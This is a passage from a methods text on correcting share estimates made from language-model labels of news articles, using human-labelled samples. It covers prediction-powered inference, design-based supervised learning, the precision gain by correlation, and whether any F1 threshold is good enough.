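The uncertainty now comes almost entirely from the gap, which the researcher estimated from only 500 articles. The 95% interval is ±2.2 points, compared with ±2.6 for the estimate of 10.0% from the human labels alone. The uncorrected interval of about ±0.2 was narrower only because it left out the model's errors.

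*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) extends this idea to averages, regressions and other estimates. The researcher computes the estimate from the model's labels on the full collection, uses the human sample to estimate how far the model's errors have shifted it, and removes the shift. In its basic form, the method requires a random sample from the same collection that the researcher did not use to develop the prompt, so the test set is suitable but the development set is not.

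Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), also works when some texts had a higher chance of selection than others. It requires that the researcher knows each text's chance and that no chance is zero. DSL replaces the model's labels with adjusted values:

adjusted value = model's label + (human label − model's label) / chance of selection

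The second term applies only to texts in the human sample. With 500 articles drawn from 100,000, each article's chance of being sampled is 1/200. A sampled security article that the model missed gets a value of 0 + 200 = 200, and a sampled article that it wrongly labeled as security gets 1 − 200 = −199. All other articles keep the model's 0 or 1. The total is 8,000 + 200 × (22 − 11) = 10,200, again 10.2 percent. The individual values make no sense as labels, but the researcher can use them as the outcome in a regression. The full method also trains a prediction model on the human labels to make the estimates more precise.

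In tests on 18 tasks, Egami and colleagues found that their correction gave estimates with low bias and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as intended. They point out that the correction depends on accurate human labels. The version they tested also does not cover studies that use the labels to explain another variable, need a correct label for each document, or apply the results to a different collection of documents.

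#### What the correction gains

When a researcher estimates the share of texts in a category, how much the model's labels improve the precision of the estimate depends on their correlation r with the human labels. For a yes/no category, r is the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the collection is much larger than the human-labelled sample and the researcher weights the model's labels optimally, n human labels combined with the model's labels give an estimate as precise as n / (1 − r²) human labels alone.

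| Correlation | Value of 500 human labels plus the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 human labels |
| 0.60 | 780 |
| 0.80 | 1,390 |
| 0.90 | 2,630 |
| 0.95 | 5,130 |

The correlation for security is 0.60, so using the model to label 100,000 articles adds the equivalent of 280 human-labelled articles. That gain is modest, though the model's labels cost little.

The simple correction, which always gives the model full weight, is more precise than using human labels alone only if the model's error rate is below roughly share × (1 − share), where share is the proportion of articles about security. At a share of 10 percent, the limit is 9 percent and the model's error rate on this label is 6.6 percent, so the correction helps. If security made up only 4 percent of the archive, the limit would be 3.8 percent and the model's error rate would be 4.1 percent, so the researcher would get a slightly narrower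 interval by ignoring the model. Newer versions of the method avoid this by estimating how much weight to give the model.

Comparing two shares takes more human labels than estimating one. With 250 labelled articles from each newspaper, correcting model Y's counts would on average restore the true difference of 2 points, but with an interval of ±3.7 points. The correction would remove the false finding, but the interval would be too wide to establish the true difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the researcher would need about 3,400 labelled articles in total, compared with 7,700 without the model.

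Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested 21 remedies. Without a correction, the model's labels gave false positives in 30 to 38 percent of cases, even when human labels replaced some of the model's. Confidence-driven inference, a related method in which people label more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong, reduced this rate to the intended 5 percent with only 100 human labels. DSL also reduced it considerably. But these corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing in human labels without a correction.

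Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled texts lowered the overall risk by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. The best remedy on average was to analyse 1,000 human labels without using the models, which gave an overall risk of about 20 percent.

That last result needs some caution. The experiment treated the result from all the human labels in a dataset as the truth, and no dataset had more than about 10,000 texts. Many had far fewer. The 1,000 labels could make up as much as 70 percent of a dataset, so they tended to give the same conclusion as the full set. Corrections also help less when the collection is only a few times larger than the labeled sample. A good model would add more in an archive of 100,000 articles.

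According to Yang, DSL needs 600 to 1,000 or more human labels to be worthwhile, because the corrected estimates often have larger standard errors. With fewer labels, an uncorrected estimate will look more precise, but the researcher has no good reason to trust that precision.

All these methods correct estimates towards the labellers' answers. If many articles support two readings, the result depends on which reading the labellers happened to choose. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. If 8 percent of articles are clearly about security and another 5 percent could reasonably go either way, the share lies between 8 and 13 percent. People judge which articles in a random sample are ambiguous, and disagreement among several models helps extend the estimate to the rest. When many articles are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful.

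### Is there an F1 that is good enough?

With a fixed minimum F1, such as 0.80, models X and Y would both just pass, although one of them reverses the finding. The classifier with an F1 of 0.63 and a share of 9.8 percent would fail, even though it gets the total almost right. A fixed minimum is still easy to apply and would screen out very poor classifiers.

A threshold can be justified for a particular use. For a share, F1 does set limits on how wrong the model can be. With a given F1 for the category, the model's share is furthest from the human one when all its errors are misses or all are false positives:

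lowest share = human share × F1 / (2 − F1)

highest share = human share × (2 − F1) / F1

| F1 for the category | Possible model share if the human share is 10 percent |
|---|---|
| 0.63 | 4.6 to 21.7 percent |
| 0.80 | 6.7 to 15.0 percent |
| 0.90 | 8.2 to 12.2 percent |
| 0.95 | 9.0 to 11.1 percent |

A researcher who can tolerate an uncorrected error of one tenth of a category's share could therefore defend a minimum F1 of about 0.95 for that category. The lower end of the confidence interval for F1 should meet this minimum, which requires a large sample. Macro F1 cannot replace the category's own score.

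Even with an F1 score of 0.95, the model could reverse the ranking of the two newspapers. The true share of security coverage is 12 percent in the North and 10 percent in the South. If the model reached 0.95 in each newspaper, but all its errors in the North were misses and all those in the South were false positives, it would put the shares at 10.9 percent and 11.1 percent. This worst case is unlikely but possible at that F1 score.

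For other uses, the minimum should apply to a different measure, such as recall when the aim is to find articles for close reading. An office that acts on individual labels without checking them needs high precision. When the researcher corrects the estimate with a random sample of human-labeled texts, the estimate is valid without a minimum, since a poor classifier only leaves the confidence interval about as wide as with human labels alone. The researcher then has to decide whether the model narrows the interval enough to be worth using.
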